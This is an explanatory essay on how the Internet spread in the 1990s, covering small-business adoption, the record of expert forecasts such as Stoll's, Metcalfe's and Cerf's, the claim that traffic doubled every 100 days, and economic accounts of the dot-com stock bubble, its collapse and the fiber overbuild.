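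Forman and colleagues attribute the gap to what economists call co-invention, the work a user has to do to make a general technology fit a particular business. E-mail needs little of this work. But a parts wholesaler that wants customers to order online has to connect its website to its stock records, correct the records that are wrong, set different prices for different customers and protect their payment details. Staff who took orders by telephone then need new jobs or new procedures. Every wholesaler has to repeat much of this work because its records and customers differ from its competitors'.

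Outside help also matters. In *City or Country* (2004), Forman and colleagues compared similar establishments in the same industry and found that those in medium-sized and large cities were about one percentage point more likely to have reached enhancement than those in rural areas. They found no such urban advantage for participation. They attribute the difference to complex projects' need for consultants and technical specialists, who are easier to find in cities.

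A firm that does the work can benefit greatly. Pratt describes how Bollinger Shipyards, which had 1,900 employees, spent $7 million on a computer system that centralized its purchasing and cut the time to build a boat by nearly 15%. Few small businesses could have afforded the system or bought enough materials to justify it.

Counting the firms that adopted a technology can also understate the economic importance of those that used it heavily. Pratt cites government figures showing that electronic orders made up 18% of the value of manufacturers' shipments in 2000, but only 0.9% of retail sales. Much of that manufacturing trade probably ran over older private networks. Williams's 2000 report cites a consulting firm's estimate that only $92 billion of the $671 billion in electronic trade between American businesses in 1998 went over the Internet.

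### A salsa shop in Pasadena

The costs and benefits are easier to see in a single firm. Monica and Perry Lopez opened Hot Hot Hot, a shop in Pasadena, California, with room for 20 customers, in November 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Hind-Site on the Web* describes how they put it on the Web in September 1994. Neither had the skills to build a site, so they hired a designer and a neighboring company, at a cost of $5,000. The neighboring company also ran the site on its computers in return for about 10% of the site's sales.

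The site attracted more than 1,500 visitors a day and brought in about a quarter of the shop's annual sales of just over $50,000. That is roughly $12,500 a year, or about two cents per visit. Monica Lopez spent two hours a day answering the site's e-mail. If she worked six days a week, the site brought in about $20 for each of those hours, after the company's share but before subtracting the cost of the sauce.

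The Lopezes had planned to open a second shop in their second year. The $5,000 website they chose instead was probably a much cheaper experiment than another lease, but it brought problems they had not foreseen. When a British customer ordered, the site charged $4.50 for postage that cost $9, and the Lopezes had to work out how to sell abroad.

Hot Hot Hot was one of the better-known successes, and the Lopezes told their story at business conferences in New York and London. The same article describes a Los Angeles baker who got an order from Maine before she learned that she needed $2,000 worth of packing equipment to ship pies, and an insurance broker whose plain $1,000 site brought in $30,000 a month in new business on top of an average of $50,000. Three firms are too few to show what was typical, but in each the website itself was a small part of the work.

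### Usefulness or pressure to keep up

Small firms generally adopted cheap communication and publicity first, often before they could show that it was profitable. Owners may have expected it to be useful, as the technology acceptance model would predict, or they may have feared being left behind. According to NFIB's summary, small-business owners for the most part had "no choice but to adopt" new technologies in some form.

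Some of the pressure to go online came from people with something to sell. In *Now He's at Home in Cyberspace*, a mattress maker in Arizona told the Los Angeles Times about a seminar where he heard that any business not on the Internet by 2000 would be out of business. The people there offered to teach him to build a website for $3,000, but he bought a book instead, and he said his revenue had doubled every year since. The prediction was wrong, since more than four in ten small employers were still not using the Internet for business in the spring of 2001.

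Pressure from customers and suppliers is different because it can't be separated from usefulness. Pratt reports that they pushed slow firms online by switching to e-mail themselves. A garage whose parts supplier prefers e-mail may feel that it has no choice, but e-mail has also become more useful to it. This kind of pressure is a network effect. Firms with 100 or more employees had largely reached this point by the end of 2000, when Forman and colleagues describe basic Internet access as something a company needed just to take part in its market.

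Pressure from competitors is harder to interpret. The head of an association of small-business advisers said in Verizon's *America's Small Businesses Find Increased Success Reaching Local Customers Online* that websites mattered more because many competitors and customers were online. A plumber without a site loses work if customers look for plumbers on the Web, but a site built to match a rival's is wasted money if they don't. Readers could not distinguish these cases from surveys that asked owners whether a site was important.

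Firms' behavior after the excitement faded is better evidence. Many dot-coms failed in 2000 and 2001, and warnings that every business had to be online became less persuasive. Yet the share of Canadian firms with a website rose every year from 2001 to 2007. Robb and Reedy cite a 2006 NFIB survey in which 51% of small employers in the United States had a site, up from 35% in 2001. If fear of missing out had been the main reason for having a website, these shares should have stopped growing or fallen.

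An observer in 2001 without those figures yet could have asked owners whether they had updated their site in the past month, whether they would pay to renew it, and what they had stopped doing because of it. A florist who had canceled a newspaper advertisement because customers now came through the website would have given up something valuable to rely on the Web. That florist would have counted the same in the 35% as one who had built a site after a seminar and never looked at it again.

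## Weighing what experts predicted

The forecast that 85% of small businesses would be doing business over the Web by 2002 was one of thousands of predictions about the Internet published in the 1990s. Many came from computer experts. If these experts had agreed with one another and usually been right, an observer could have relied on their predictions and ignored the surveys.

### Whether the experts agreed

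Researchers at Elon University collected these predictions twice. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) covers 244 predictive statements found in the press of 1993 to 1995, chiefly the New York Times and Wired magazine. Most of the people who made them expected the Internet to greatly change society, the economy and schools. The doubters were mostly journalists, who often added a skeptical line to remind readers that a prediction was not a fact.

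A year later, a professor and 65 undergraduates compiled the much larger *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. According to Elon University, they listed 200 "Internet personalities", then spent eight months searching for those names, and also recorded predictions by anyone else they came across. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are over-represented because both had written books about the future.

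This method has the same weakness as Georgia Tech's survey of volunteers. People who thought the Internet unimportant had little reason to write about it and were unlikely to become Internet personalities. The collections show that Internet insiders were optimistic, but they don't show what most economists or telephone executives thought.

Both projects sorted the predictions by topic, and the larger one also sorted the people who made them into eight groups, such as entrepreneurs, journalists and research scientists. Neither project scored the predictions as right or wrong. On several topics, most of the people broadly agreed. Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions* describes a general expectation that people would have wider social networks, copy digital products freely and face more surveillance. But these predictions are about what would happen to people once they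 were online. Few of the 244 statements gave a date or a number, so a reader who accepted all of them still would not have known whether to expect a tenth or half of households to be online by 2000.

The insiders also disagreed about what the Web was for. According to Book and Frontani, Berners-Lee worried that Mosaic's pictures would clog the network and that people would use a serious medium for fun, while Andreessen thought the public would not use the Web without pictures. Although Berners-Lee had designed the Web, Andreessen was right about its audience, since many of the people who joined later went online mainly for pleasure.

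Most forecasters wrote about access to information and paid less attention to conversation. Only one of the 244 statements concerned chatting online, and it came from a journalist who doubted that chat could replace meeting in person. The HomeNet families had also given conversation too little weight before they went online.

### Stoll on information and shopping

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, published the most famous attack on the Internet in Newsweek in February 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints it. Stoll drew on what he had seen to argue against people who expected computer networks to transform schools, shops and government. He had searched the Web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spent 15 minutes sorting through the results without finding it. A candidate for county executive in a rich part of New York State had put all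 his press releases online, and fewer than 30 voters had looked at them.

Stoll objected that online shopping had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole Internet did in a month.

The objection about payment soon failed. Even by the lowest estimate from the Nielsen survey, 1.5 million Americans had bought something on the Web by August 1995, and the Associated Press later reported 10 million American and Canadian buyers by the end of 1997. Many customers did not need salespeople either. Amazon's sales rose from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998).

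Stoll's broader point, that shops would not become obsolete, was right for the rest of the decade. Online orders made up only 0.9% of retail sales in 2000. Dave Chalk, a more hopeful forecaster quoted by Book and Frontani, had expected 5% by then, an estimate he had deliberately kept low.

Stoll's complaint about unreliable information was also fair, but people went online anyway. A parent could e-mail a daughter at college even if the Web gave the wrong date for the Battle of Trafalgar. Stoll thought networks isolated people, but a few months later most people who used e-mail for personal reasons told the Times Mirror Center that it had increased their contact with family and friends.

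In the column, Stoll doubted that the Internet would do people much good, but he did not predict that few would go online. He was also judging the Internet just before the Web became popular, and he wrote little about the Web even in his book of that spring, according to *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018).

### Metcalfe on overload and flat fees

Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a widely used way of connecting computers within a building. In InfoWorld on December 4, 1995, he predicted that the Internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. According to Elon University, he cited as evidence that it was already overloaded at times, such as when the verdict in the O.J. Simpson murder trial came out. He also thought that flat fees could never pay for the capacity that growth required, since customers who used the network more did not pay more.

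Metcalfe preferred to charge people for what they used, through tiny electronic payments. In another 1995 column, quoted by Elon University, he suggested ten cents an hour as an example. At that price, a customer would have had to spend about 200 hours a month online to pay as much as America Online's flat fee of $19.95, so his system might not have raised more money.

Metcalfe was right that the network was under strain. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, later asked network engineers about these years and posted a summary of their answers. They remembered demand surging in 1995 and 1996. Equipment makers could not keep up, and the shortage of capacity was one reason traffic grew more slowly in 1997. America Online's busy signals that winter were the kind of trouble Metcalfe expected from flat fees.

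An overloaded network does not have to collapse. Users put up with delays, and companies with customers waiting had good reason to add equipment, which they did in 1997 and 1998. America Online kept growing even after it raised its flat fee.

Metcalfe's argument about telephone companies went wrong in a similar way. According to Elon University, he expected the local monopolies to leave people with slow connections, which would choke the Web. Connections did stay slow. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that most of the world's Internet users still had modems of 28 kilobits a second or less around the end of 2000. But hundreds of millions of people were online by then. In a passage quoted by Elon University, Metcalfe also said that there would be little commerce without a cheap form of digital money, but shoppers used credit cards instead.

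Metcalfe predicted that the Internet would collapse because he worried that more people would use it than it could carry. His prediction often appears beside Stoll's as an example of doubt about the Internet, but his evidence suggested that the public wanted it. In a column of March 1996, reposted in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), he was optimistic about the long run and cited IDC's forecast of more than 200 million Web users in 2000. The collapse did not come, and in April 1997 he blended his column with water and ate it in front of a conference audience, according to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015).

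### Krugman on the economy

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine Red Herring that the Internet's growth would slow drastically, because most people have nothing to say to each other. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the Internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

Krugman was attacking Metcalfe's law, which does exaggerate the value of large networks. But someone may pay for e-mail just to reach a few friends. The share of American adults online rose from 41% in late 1998 to 68% in 2005.

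His prediction about the economy is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to separate the Internet's effect from that of computers in general. Other economists shared some of his doubts. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that government data held little direct evidence that information technology had made other industries much more productive. Jeffrey Sachs, another prominent economist, was far more enthusiastic. In *The Internet and the Economic Boom in the United States*, he praised the department's report and was astounded by the growth of business online.

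The dispute had little bearing on whether households would go online. E-mail from a grandchild may be worth $20 a month to a retired couple without making any industry more productive.

### Negroponte, Cerf and Gates

Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. According to NetValley, the research firm Nua put the number at 369 million in August of that year, so his guess was too high by a factor of 2.7. The International Telecommunication Union's estimates did not reach a billion until around 2005. Stoll mocked Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books over the Internet, but Amazon's customers were doing so within a few years. Negroponte was wrong, however, that by 2000 more people would entertain themselves on the Internet than watch the television networks.

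Vinton Cerf, who helped design the Internet, made much more accurate predictions. Book and Frontani quote his 1992 prediction, made before Mosaic existed, that the United States would have 100 million Internet users by the end of the decade. The Pew Internet & American Life Project counted 104 million adults with access at the end of 2000. In 1994 Cerf predicted 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade, and Nua's count passed that level during the first eight months of 2000. His main mistake was in 1992, when he expected only tens of millions of users outside the United States. There turned out to be more than 200 million.

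An observer in 1994 could not have known that Cerf's number was better than Negroponte's. Both men were eminent, and neither explained in the quotations how he reached his figure. When many people guess, some will come close by luck, so a single success is weak evidence of skill.

In a May 1995 memo to Microsoft's senior staff, "The Internet Tidal Wave," Bill Gates argued that the Internet now had enough users to attract publishers, whose pages would attract more users. He had spent ten hours browsing the Web and found almost nothing in Microsoft's file formats, and he noted that Netscape had about 70% of the browser market. He expected virtually every personal computer to be connected eventually. By the end of 1998, about 62% of American households with a computer had Internet access.

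Other people could check these observations, which makes the memo more useful than most predictions of the time. Gates could also help make his forecast come true, and Microsoft soon built a browser into Windows. His memo was therefore good evidence that the Web would become easier to access, but weaker evidence that people would like it.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the Department of Commerce said in the introduction to its report that Internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. A later chapter credits the figure to UUNET, a company that sold Internet connections and stood to gain if customers believed it. The Associated Press then reported the figure as something "the government said."

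Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, every year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested a similar claim, that traffic was doubling every three months, which would multiply it by 16 a year.

The main American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have become almost 17 million times as large. Divided among 500 million people, a generous estimate of the number of users, that would have been 1.5 million bits a second each, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry less than a fiftieth of that, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

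Odlyzko found that American traffic had been doubling about once a year, by which he meant annual growth of 70% to 150%. It had doubled every three or four months only in 1995 and 1996. On a link between Switzerland and the United States, traffic into Switzerland grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, or about 20-fold in all. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown more than 160,000-fold.

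In October 1998, six months after the government's report, Coffman and Odlyzko published a correction in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, which put the growth of traffic at about 100% a year. Yet in October 2000 Business Week was still printing the claim that traffic doubled every three months, as Odlyzko notes in *Internet traffic growth*. The claim persisted partly because there was a lack of public data. After the government's backbone closed in 1995, Internet providers would not release their figures, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet.

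Many experts knew the claim was false and kept quiet. According to Odlyzko's summary of the engineers' answers, experienced staff at large providers could tell it was false from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and from what equipment suppliers told them. Some did not want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim helpful when they asked their managers for money. One provider, Genuity, feared that if it gave a lower figure, people would think it was losing customers. Newer engineers at small firms were more likely to believe the claim, because their own traffic had sometimes grown that fast.

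Even the network's founders disagreed about how fast traffic was growing. Lawrence Roberts, who had led development of the Internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001. According to Caslon, Cerf thought 80% to 100% a year was more likely and doubted that traffic had ever grown by 300% or 400%. Cerf was closer to Odlyzko's measurements for most of the decade, but he was wrong about 1995 and 1996.

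The claim encouraged companies to build much more capacity than their customers needed, and investors suffered when the excess became clear. But it was weak evidence about adoption, since traffic can rise because existing users download more. A skeptic who learned in 1998 that the traffic figure was false and concluded that the public was losing interest would also have been wrong.

The Department of Commerce's comparison of how quickly radio and the Internet were adopted was also misleading. The department reported that radio had existed for 38 years before it had 50 million listeners, while the Internet reached 50 million people in four years. It counted radio's years from its invention but the Internet's only from its opening to the general public. Counting from the start of the Arpanet in 1969 would have given the Internet more than 25 years.

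### Lists of failed predictions

Stoll and Metcalfe are famous today largely because writers keep putting them on lists such as Tait's *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (2016). These lists can't show how often experts were wrong, because they include only predictions that failed. If 90% of the 4,200 statements in Elon's database had been correct, the other 420 would still have been enough for dozens of lists. A writer could use the same database to make experts look prescient by quoting Cerf on the number of users and Negroponte on buying books.

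The lists also spread errors. The Hustle introduces Stoll's column with a supposed quotation in which he says that hardware and software will stop improving in the mid-1990s, but the column printed below it contains no such sentence. Stoll later admitted that what he had actually written was wrong. Tait puts the number of Internet users in 2000 at 738 million, twice Nua's estimate. That appears to be the International Telecommunication Union's figure for mobile phone subscriptions.

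Sorting the failed predictions by the kind of mistake is more useful than counting them.

| Kind of mistake | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Overload would make the Internet collapse in 1996 (Metcalfe) | Service was often slow, but companies added capacity |
| Demand | Shoppers would not buy without salespeople (Stoll) | About 10 million Americans and Canadians had bought online by the end of 1997 |
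| Timing | A billion people would be online by 2000 (Negroponte) | There were about 369 million, and a billion around 2005 |
| Who would profit | Producers would sell directly to the public, without middlemen (several forecasters) | Companies such as Amazon became large middlemen |

Forecasters can be wrong about demand, timing or who will make money, but only mistakes about demand concern whether people want a technology. Mistakes about timing can still be expensive. A company that built for a billion users in 2000 would have had to wait five years for most of them. Forecasters were especially poor at predicting who would make money. Book and Frontani found only one forecaster, the technology writer Esther Dyson, who expected middlemen to become more important. They also found only one prediction about Internet service providers, although most Americans were soon paying a provider.

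### How accurate technology forecasts have been

A fair test needs predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out. George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) used a random sample of 1,556 predictions that Americans had made in public. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and expertise in the technology in question made no difference. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

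Forecasts about computers have a better record. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviews 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely in 1967 to arrive by the end of the century. Judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in every other field. Computing had become cheaper and faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, which made it easier to predict what would become possible, but not which products people would buy.

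Book and Frontani cite J. Scott Armstrong for the finding that high school students predict the success of technologies as well as industry experts do. But in the study they list, *Prediction of Consumer Behavior by Experts and Novices* (1991), Armstrong asked 16 academics, 12 practitioners and 43 high school students to predict the results of published research on consumers. The practitioners were right 58% of the time, the students 57% and the academics 51%, and no group did better than chance. The results suggest that knowing the research on consumers does not help much in predicting what consumers will do, but they don't show that students can pick successful technologies.

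Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked experts four times what life with the Internet would be like in 2020. Elon University's *Imagining The Internet Digital Life 2020 Looking Back Looking Forward* (2020) compares their answers with what happened, but only for eight trends that its authors picked afterward, so it cannot provide an overall success rate.

### When to trust experts and when to ask users

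Experts are most useful on questions their work lets them measure. Network engineers could see how much traffic their cables carried, and Odlyzko could show with arithmetic that a popular claim was impossible. Users could not have known whether the network was about to run out of capacity. Even on these questions, an observer needed to ask for the measurements and consider whether the person giving them sold equipment or was competing for a budget.

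Experts are also the main source of evidence before a technology has users to study. In 1992 almost nobody outside research had seen the Web, so a survey of the public would have been useless. An engineer could at least have explained what the system would be able to do and what might make it cheaper.

By 1995 millions of people were online, and their behavior was better evidence of demand than Stoll's or Negroponte's views of human nature. Metcalfe knew why a connection might be slow, but he had no special knowledge of how long users would wait for a page to load.

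Evidence about users could sometimes settle a disagreement within months. According to Metcalfe's column of March 1996, an IDC analyst predicted at the end of 1995 that many disappointed people would give up the Web during 1996. When Pew called users back that October, about five in six of those it reached were still going online.

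## Reading the stock-market boom and bust

Internet shares rose far faster than Internet use until March 2000, then collapsed while use kept growing. An observer in the late 1990s might have trusted the stock market more than experts or surveys, because people who buy shares risk their own money and so have a reason to be careful that many forecasters lack.

### From Netscape's flotation to the low of 2002

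Netscape first sold shares to the public on August 9, 1995, eight months after its browser appeared. It offered them at $28, and they ended the day at $58.25. Hundreds of other Internet companies followed. *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006) examines 456 that went public between 1996 and 2000, nearly all of them on the Nasdaq, a stock exchange popular with young technology companies.

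The Nasdaq Composite, an index of share prices on the Nasdaq exchange, stood at 1,114 in August 1996. It peaked at a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, as Pastor and Veronesi recount in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004). In October 2002 it fell back to 1,114, a loss of 78% from the peak. Between August 1996 and October 2002, the share of American adults online in Pew Research Center's surveys rose from about 22% to 59%, growth that someone judging the Internet's progress by the index's net change would have missed.

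Shares in Internet companies moved even more than the index. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found that the shares of about 400 of these companies returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. By then the companies made up 6% of the value of all American public companies and 20% of the trading. The gains had disappeared by the end of 2000. According to Schultz, Internet shares lost 58% of their value, or nearly $700 billion, in the five weeks after March 10.

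### How optimists can set the price

An investor who thinks a stock is too cheap can buy it, but one who thinks it is too expensive, and does not own any, has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying one back later to return to the lender. A short seller who sells at $80 and buys back at $50 makes $30, minus fees. If the price rises to $300 instead, the short seller loses $220.

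Ofek and Richardson, two finance professors at New York University, think limits on short selling explain much of the boom. Investors had little history by which to judge internet companies, so they disagreed widely about what the companies were worth. A stock's price normally reflects the views of both optimists and pessimists. But as Ofek and Richardson explain in an earlier draft, if pessimists cannot sell short as much as they would like, their opinions count for less and the price moves toward what the optimists believe.

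Lock-ups also made shares scarce. A company going public typically sold only 15% to 20% of its shares. The founders, employees and early investors who owned the rest signed lock-up agreements, which barred them from selling for a fixed period, usually six months. After that, they were free to sell.

Suppose 100 investors are each willing to own one share in a new company, and they value it at $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100. The company sells 20 shares to the public. The 20 investors who value them most buy them, and the price settles at about $80, the most the next investor would pay. The average investor values the share at about $50 but can only decline to buy.

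If the doubters could borrow shares freely and each sold one, the price would fall to about $40. The 60 investors who valued a share above $40 would own 60 shares, the original 20 and the 40 that the doubters had borrowed and sold.

Now suppose that nobody can sell short, but the lock-up ends and insiders sell 30 shares. Now 50 investors must own the 50 shares on the market, and the 50th keenest will pay only about $50. The price drops from $80 to $50 although nobody has changed their mind about the company. Ofek and Richardson argue that in the real market, falling prices then drove away people who had bought only because prices were rising.

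### The evidence on short selling and lock-ups

Ofek and Richardson compared Internet companies with others in early 2000, near the peak.

| Early 2000 | Internet companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold short (average) | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Interest paid on short sellers' deposits (average) | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Shares held by institutions (median) | 25.9% | 40.2% |

The second row measures how hard it was to borrow shares. A short seller leaves the money from the sale with the lender as a deposit and earns interest on it. When many people want to borrow the same shares, lenders can pay less interest. The last row suggests that amateurs owned a larger fraction of Internet companies than of other companies, and Ofek and Richardson expected amateurs to be more optimistic. But not all professionals doubted Internet companies. These companies made up 52% of the stock portfolio Yale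 University reported to regulators, though that portfolio was worth only $222 million.

First-day trading supports the same conclusion. Shares in newly listed Internet companies typically rose by 125% on the first day when large trades, which usually involve institutions, made up a relatively small part of the trading, compared with 27% when large trades were more common.

The researchers then measured excess returns, a share's return minus the return on an index of Internet shares, around the end of lock-ups. Excess returns added up to −5.3% in the 11 trading days up to the end of the lock-up and another −3.3% over the next ten days. When lock-ups ended, the number of insiders selling at each company rose from fewer than one a month to about four, and stayed near that level for half a year.

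Their most striking figure is a long-run excess return as low as −33%. Most of it comes from comparing two periods. Before the crash, companies whose insiders were still locked up beat an index of Internet shares by 0.23% a day. After the lock-up ended, they beat it by 0.01% a day. The difference, 0.22 percentage points a day, comes to 26% over six months, and the rest is the fall around the end of the lock-up. Apart from that fall, the shares roughly kept pace with the index. They had stopped doing unusually well, which fits the theory, but they had not lost a third of their value relative to other Internet shares.

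After March 2000 the difference vanished. Ofek and Richardson suggest that by then the crash had already changed the optimists' minds.

They also use lock-ups to explain the crash. By the summer of 2000 insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion worth of Internet shares. Schultz tested this explanation by comparing companies during the five-week collapse. If sales by insiders had caused the collapse, companies whose insiders were still locked up should have held their value better, but they did worse. The number of lock-ups ending on a given day also made little difference to Internet shares in general. But he did find that a company's own shares lost about 7% relative to the market in the six days up to the end of its lock-up.

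Lock-ups therefore help explain when individual shares fell, but probably not why all of them fell together. In the published version of his paper (2008), Schultz attributes most of the collapse to a poor market overall, particularly for growth companies. His test does not rule out a weaker form of the theory, in which insiders' sales at some companies frightened investors into selling shares in all of them.

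Other researchers doubt that pessimists were unable to short dot-com shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *You could have shorted dot coms, you just didn't* describes a year of records, up to October 1999, showing that a large bank that held shares for institutions lent dot-com shares extensively to short sellers. The records cover only one bank, so they cannot show that everyone could borrow, and they end before the final months of the boom.

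Investors could also bet against a share with options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell it later at a price fixed today. A combination of options can produce the same result as selling short, without borrowing the share. If short selling was restricted, shares should have cost more than the equivalent combination of options. Ofek and Richardson found such gaps in 36% of the pairs of options they checked on Internet companies, but also in 24% of those on other companies, so many of the gaps had causes other than short-selling limits. Battalio and Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble*, used prices from within the trading day and found almost no gaps. They conclude that ordinary investors could have bet against Internet shares cheaply.

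Fear of large losses would have kept many doubters from betting against Internet shares, even if they had no trouble borrowing shares to sell short. Ofek and Richardson's index of Internet shares rose from 200 to 830 in the year to November 1999. Someone who sold $100 of these shares short at the start of that year would have been down $315 by the end of it. By the end of 2000 the index was back near its level of three years earlier, so the pessimists were right, but few people could have afforded to wait that long.

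### How uncertainty can justify a high price

Pastor and Veronesi, of the University of Chicago, argue that the prices of early 2000 were not necessarily a mistake. They start from a standard formula for the value of a share:

value = dividend / (r − g)

The dividend is what the company will pay out per share next year, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly rate at which the dividend will grow, forever. If the dividend is $1, r is 10% and g is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $1 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $20.

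Now suppose that g is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share is worth $12.50 if g is 2% and $50 if it is 8%, an average of $31.25. Investors still expect growth of 5% on average, but the share is worth over 50% more than if 5% growth were certain, because the good outcome adds $30 to its value and the bad one takes away only $7.50. An observer who ignored the uncertainty would conclude from the $31.25 price that investors expected growth of 6.8%.

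Pastor and Veronesi give a more dramatic example, a share that costs 50 times its dividend when investors require a return of 20% a year. If growth is certain, the dividend has to grow by 18% a year to justify that price. If growth could be anything from about 6% to just under 20%, an average of 13% is enough. But more than 60% of the value comes from the 7% of cases in which the dividend grows by over 19% a year forever. No company could do that, since it would eventually outgrow the economy.

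Their full model avoids this problem by assuming that competitors eventually end unusually high profits, after an average of 20 years for the Nasdaq as a whole. It also uses book value (the accounting value of a company's assets minus its debts) instead of dividends, which many technology companies did not pay. On March 10, 2000, the Nasdaq companies together were worth 8.55 times their book value.

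Suppose that investors expected these companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, and that they required shares in general to return 3 points more than safe investments. If investors were certain about future profits, the model would give a ratio of 4.87. For the ratio to be 8.55, their uncertainty about average profits must have a standard deviation of 3.38 points. With that much uncertainty, the index's volatility should be about 47% a year. Its actual volatility in 2000 was between 41% and 47%.

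The best evidence for this account is that the model matches both the price of the Nasdaq index and its volatility. This evidence is not decisive, because prices would also have swung widely if speculators had kept changing their minds. Nor can the model explain the price by uncertainty alone. If investors had expected Nasdaq companies to be no more profitable than others, matching the price would require so much uncertainty that the index should have been about twice as volatile as it was.

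The model fits some companies better than others. Yahoo's price made sense if the company had about one chance in 152 of becoming as profitable as Microsoft had been in the previous 12 years. Amazon and Priceline, a travel site, were the hardest to explain. Amazon lost $1.26 in 1999 for every dollar of its book value, yet to justify its price, investors would have had to expect its annual profitability to exceed that of older companies by about 10 percentage points.

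Pastor and Veronesi attribute the fall in prices to bad news about profits. Nasdaq companies earned 9% on their book value in 1999 and lost 3% in 2000. In the model, investors who learned this would have cut the ratio of price to book value from 6.9 to 3.4 over the year, close to the actual fall to 3.5. But the calculation compares only the end of 1999 with the end of 2000, so it does not explain why Internet shares lost more than half their value in five weeks.

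Some price changes are also hard to attribute to either profits or uncertainty. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, cite a study in which companies' shares rose after they added "dot com" to their names. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and claim only that the general level of prices can be explained without irrationality.

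The two accounts differ on whether investors made a mistake, but both give reason to be cautious about using share prices to forecast adoption. In both, prices can rise even if nobody expects more users than before. This can happen because the most optimistic buyers are competing for a few available shares, in Ofek and Richardson's account, or because the future has become harder to predict, in Pastor and Veronesi's.

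### What happened to the dot-coms

High share prices gave dot-coms a lot of money to spend. Many of them, and the venture capitalists who bought shares in them, believed in a strategy called "get big fast." A company would spend heavily on advertising and equipment to win customers before its rivals did, and accept losses for a few years, expecting to profit later from its lead. The strategy makes sense for a service with a strong network effect, but less sense for an online grocer, whose customers in Chicago gain little when it opens in Atlanta.

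According to Goldfarb and colleagues, investors had little evidence about whether the strategy worked until early 2000. They judged the 1998 Christmas season by sales and customer numbers, and hardly asked about profits. Online sales at Christmas 1999 were two or three times as high, but by then investors were asking whether the companies could make money, and many could not. Doubts about dot-coms were growing while more people than ever were buying from them.

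Goldfarb and colleagues found that 48% of the Internet companies they studied were still operating in 2004, including some under new owners, although stories about famous failures had left the impression that nearly all dot-coms closed. They used business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a single venture capital firm to identify 788 companies that had built a website and had something to sell. A little over half of the companies lasted five years. After 1999 about 14% closed each year, similar to the rates among American carmakers between 1900 and 1909 and television makers in the early 1950s (both 15%).

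The sample leaves out another 205 Internet companies that sent in plans but never launched. Including them would lower the survival rate to about 38%. This lower rate measures how many ideas, rather than launched companies, became lasting businesses, and is more useful to someone deciding whether to fund an idea.

The researchers found no sign that companies that had raised more money were more likely to survive. Of 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million, 69 closed, 17 were sold or gave investors some other chance to cash in, and 52 were still running as private companies. Investors lost 44.5% a year on the first two groups combined. That figure leaves out the 52, so the final result may be better. If each of the 52 eventually paid investors as much as the 17 had on average, the return on all 138 would be about 11% a year, which is still low for such risky investments.

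Goldfarb and colleagues conclude from the survival rate that too few companies entered the market. Webvan, an online grocer, spent about $1 billion on one way of delivering food and failed. They argue that dozens of small firms could have used the same money to try different methods in different cities. But people who believed the first big company would win had no reason to start a small one, so the small firms that did start faced little competition and tended to last.

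The researchers acknowledge that the survival rate is their only direct evidence for this claim, and it has another possible explanation. A small website cost little to maintain, as small-business owners had reported in 2001. A dot-com with few employees could survive for years on modest sales even with many competitors, whereas a carmaker in 1905 needed a factory.

### Too much fiber

Telephone and network companies made a similar bet on a larger scale. In the late 1990s they laid fiber-optic cables, bundles of glass strands that carry data as pulses of light, across continents and under oceans. On land, much of the cost is for permission and digging, so a company already digging a trench had good reason to lay many more strands than it needed. Several companies did this along the same routes. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one strand, each carrying separate data,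 which multiplied the capacity again.

Traffic was roughly doubling every year, but many builders had planned for the much faster growth that UUNET claimed. Because a full cable costs little more to run than an empty one, owners with idle strands were better off accepting a low price than none, and competition pushed prices below what they needed to repay their loans. Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

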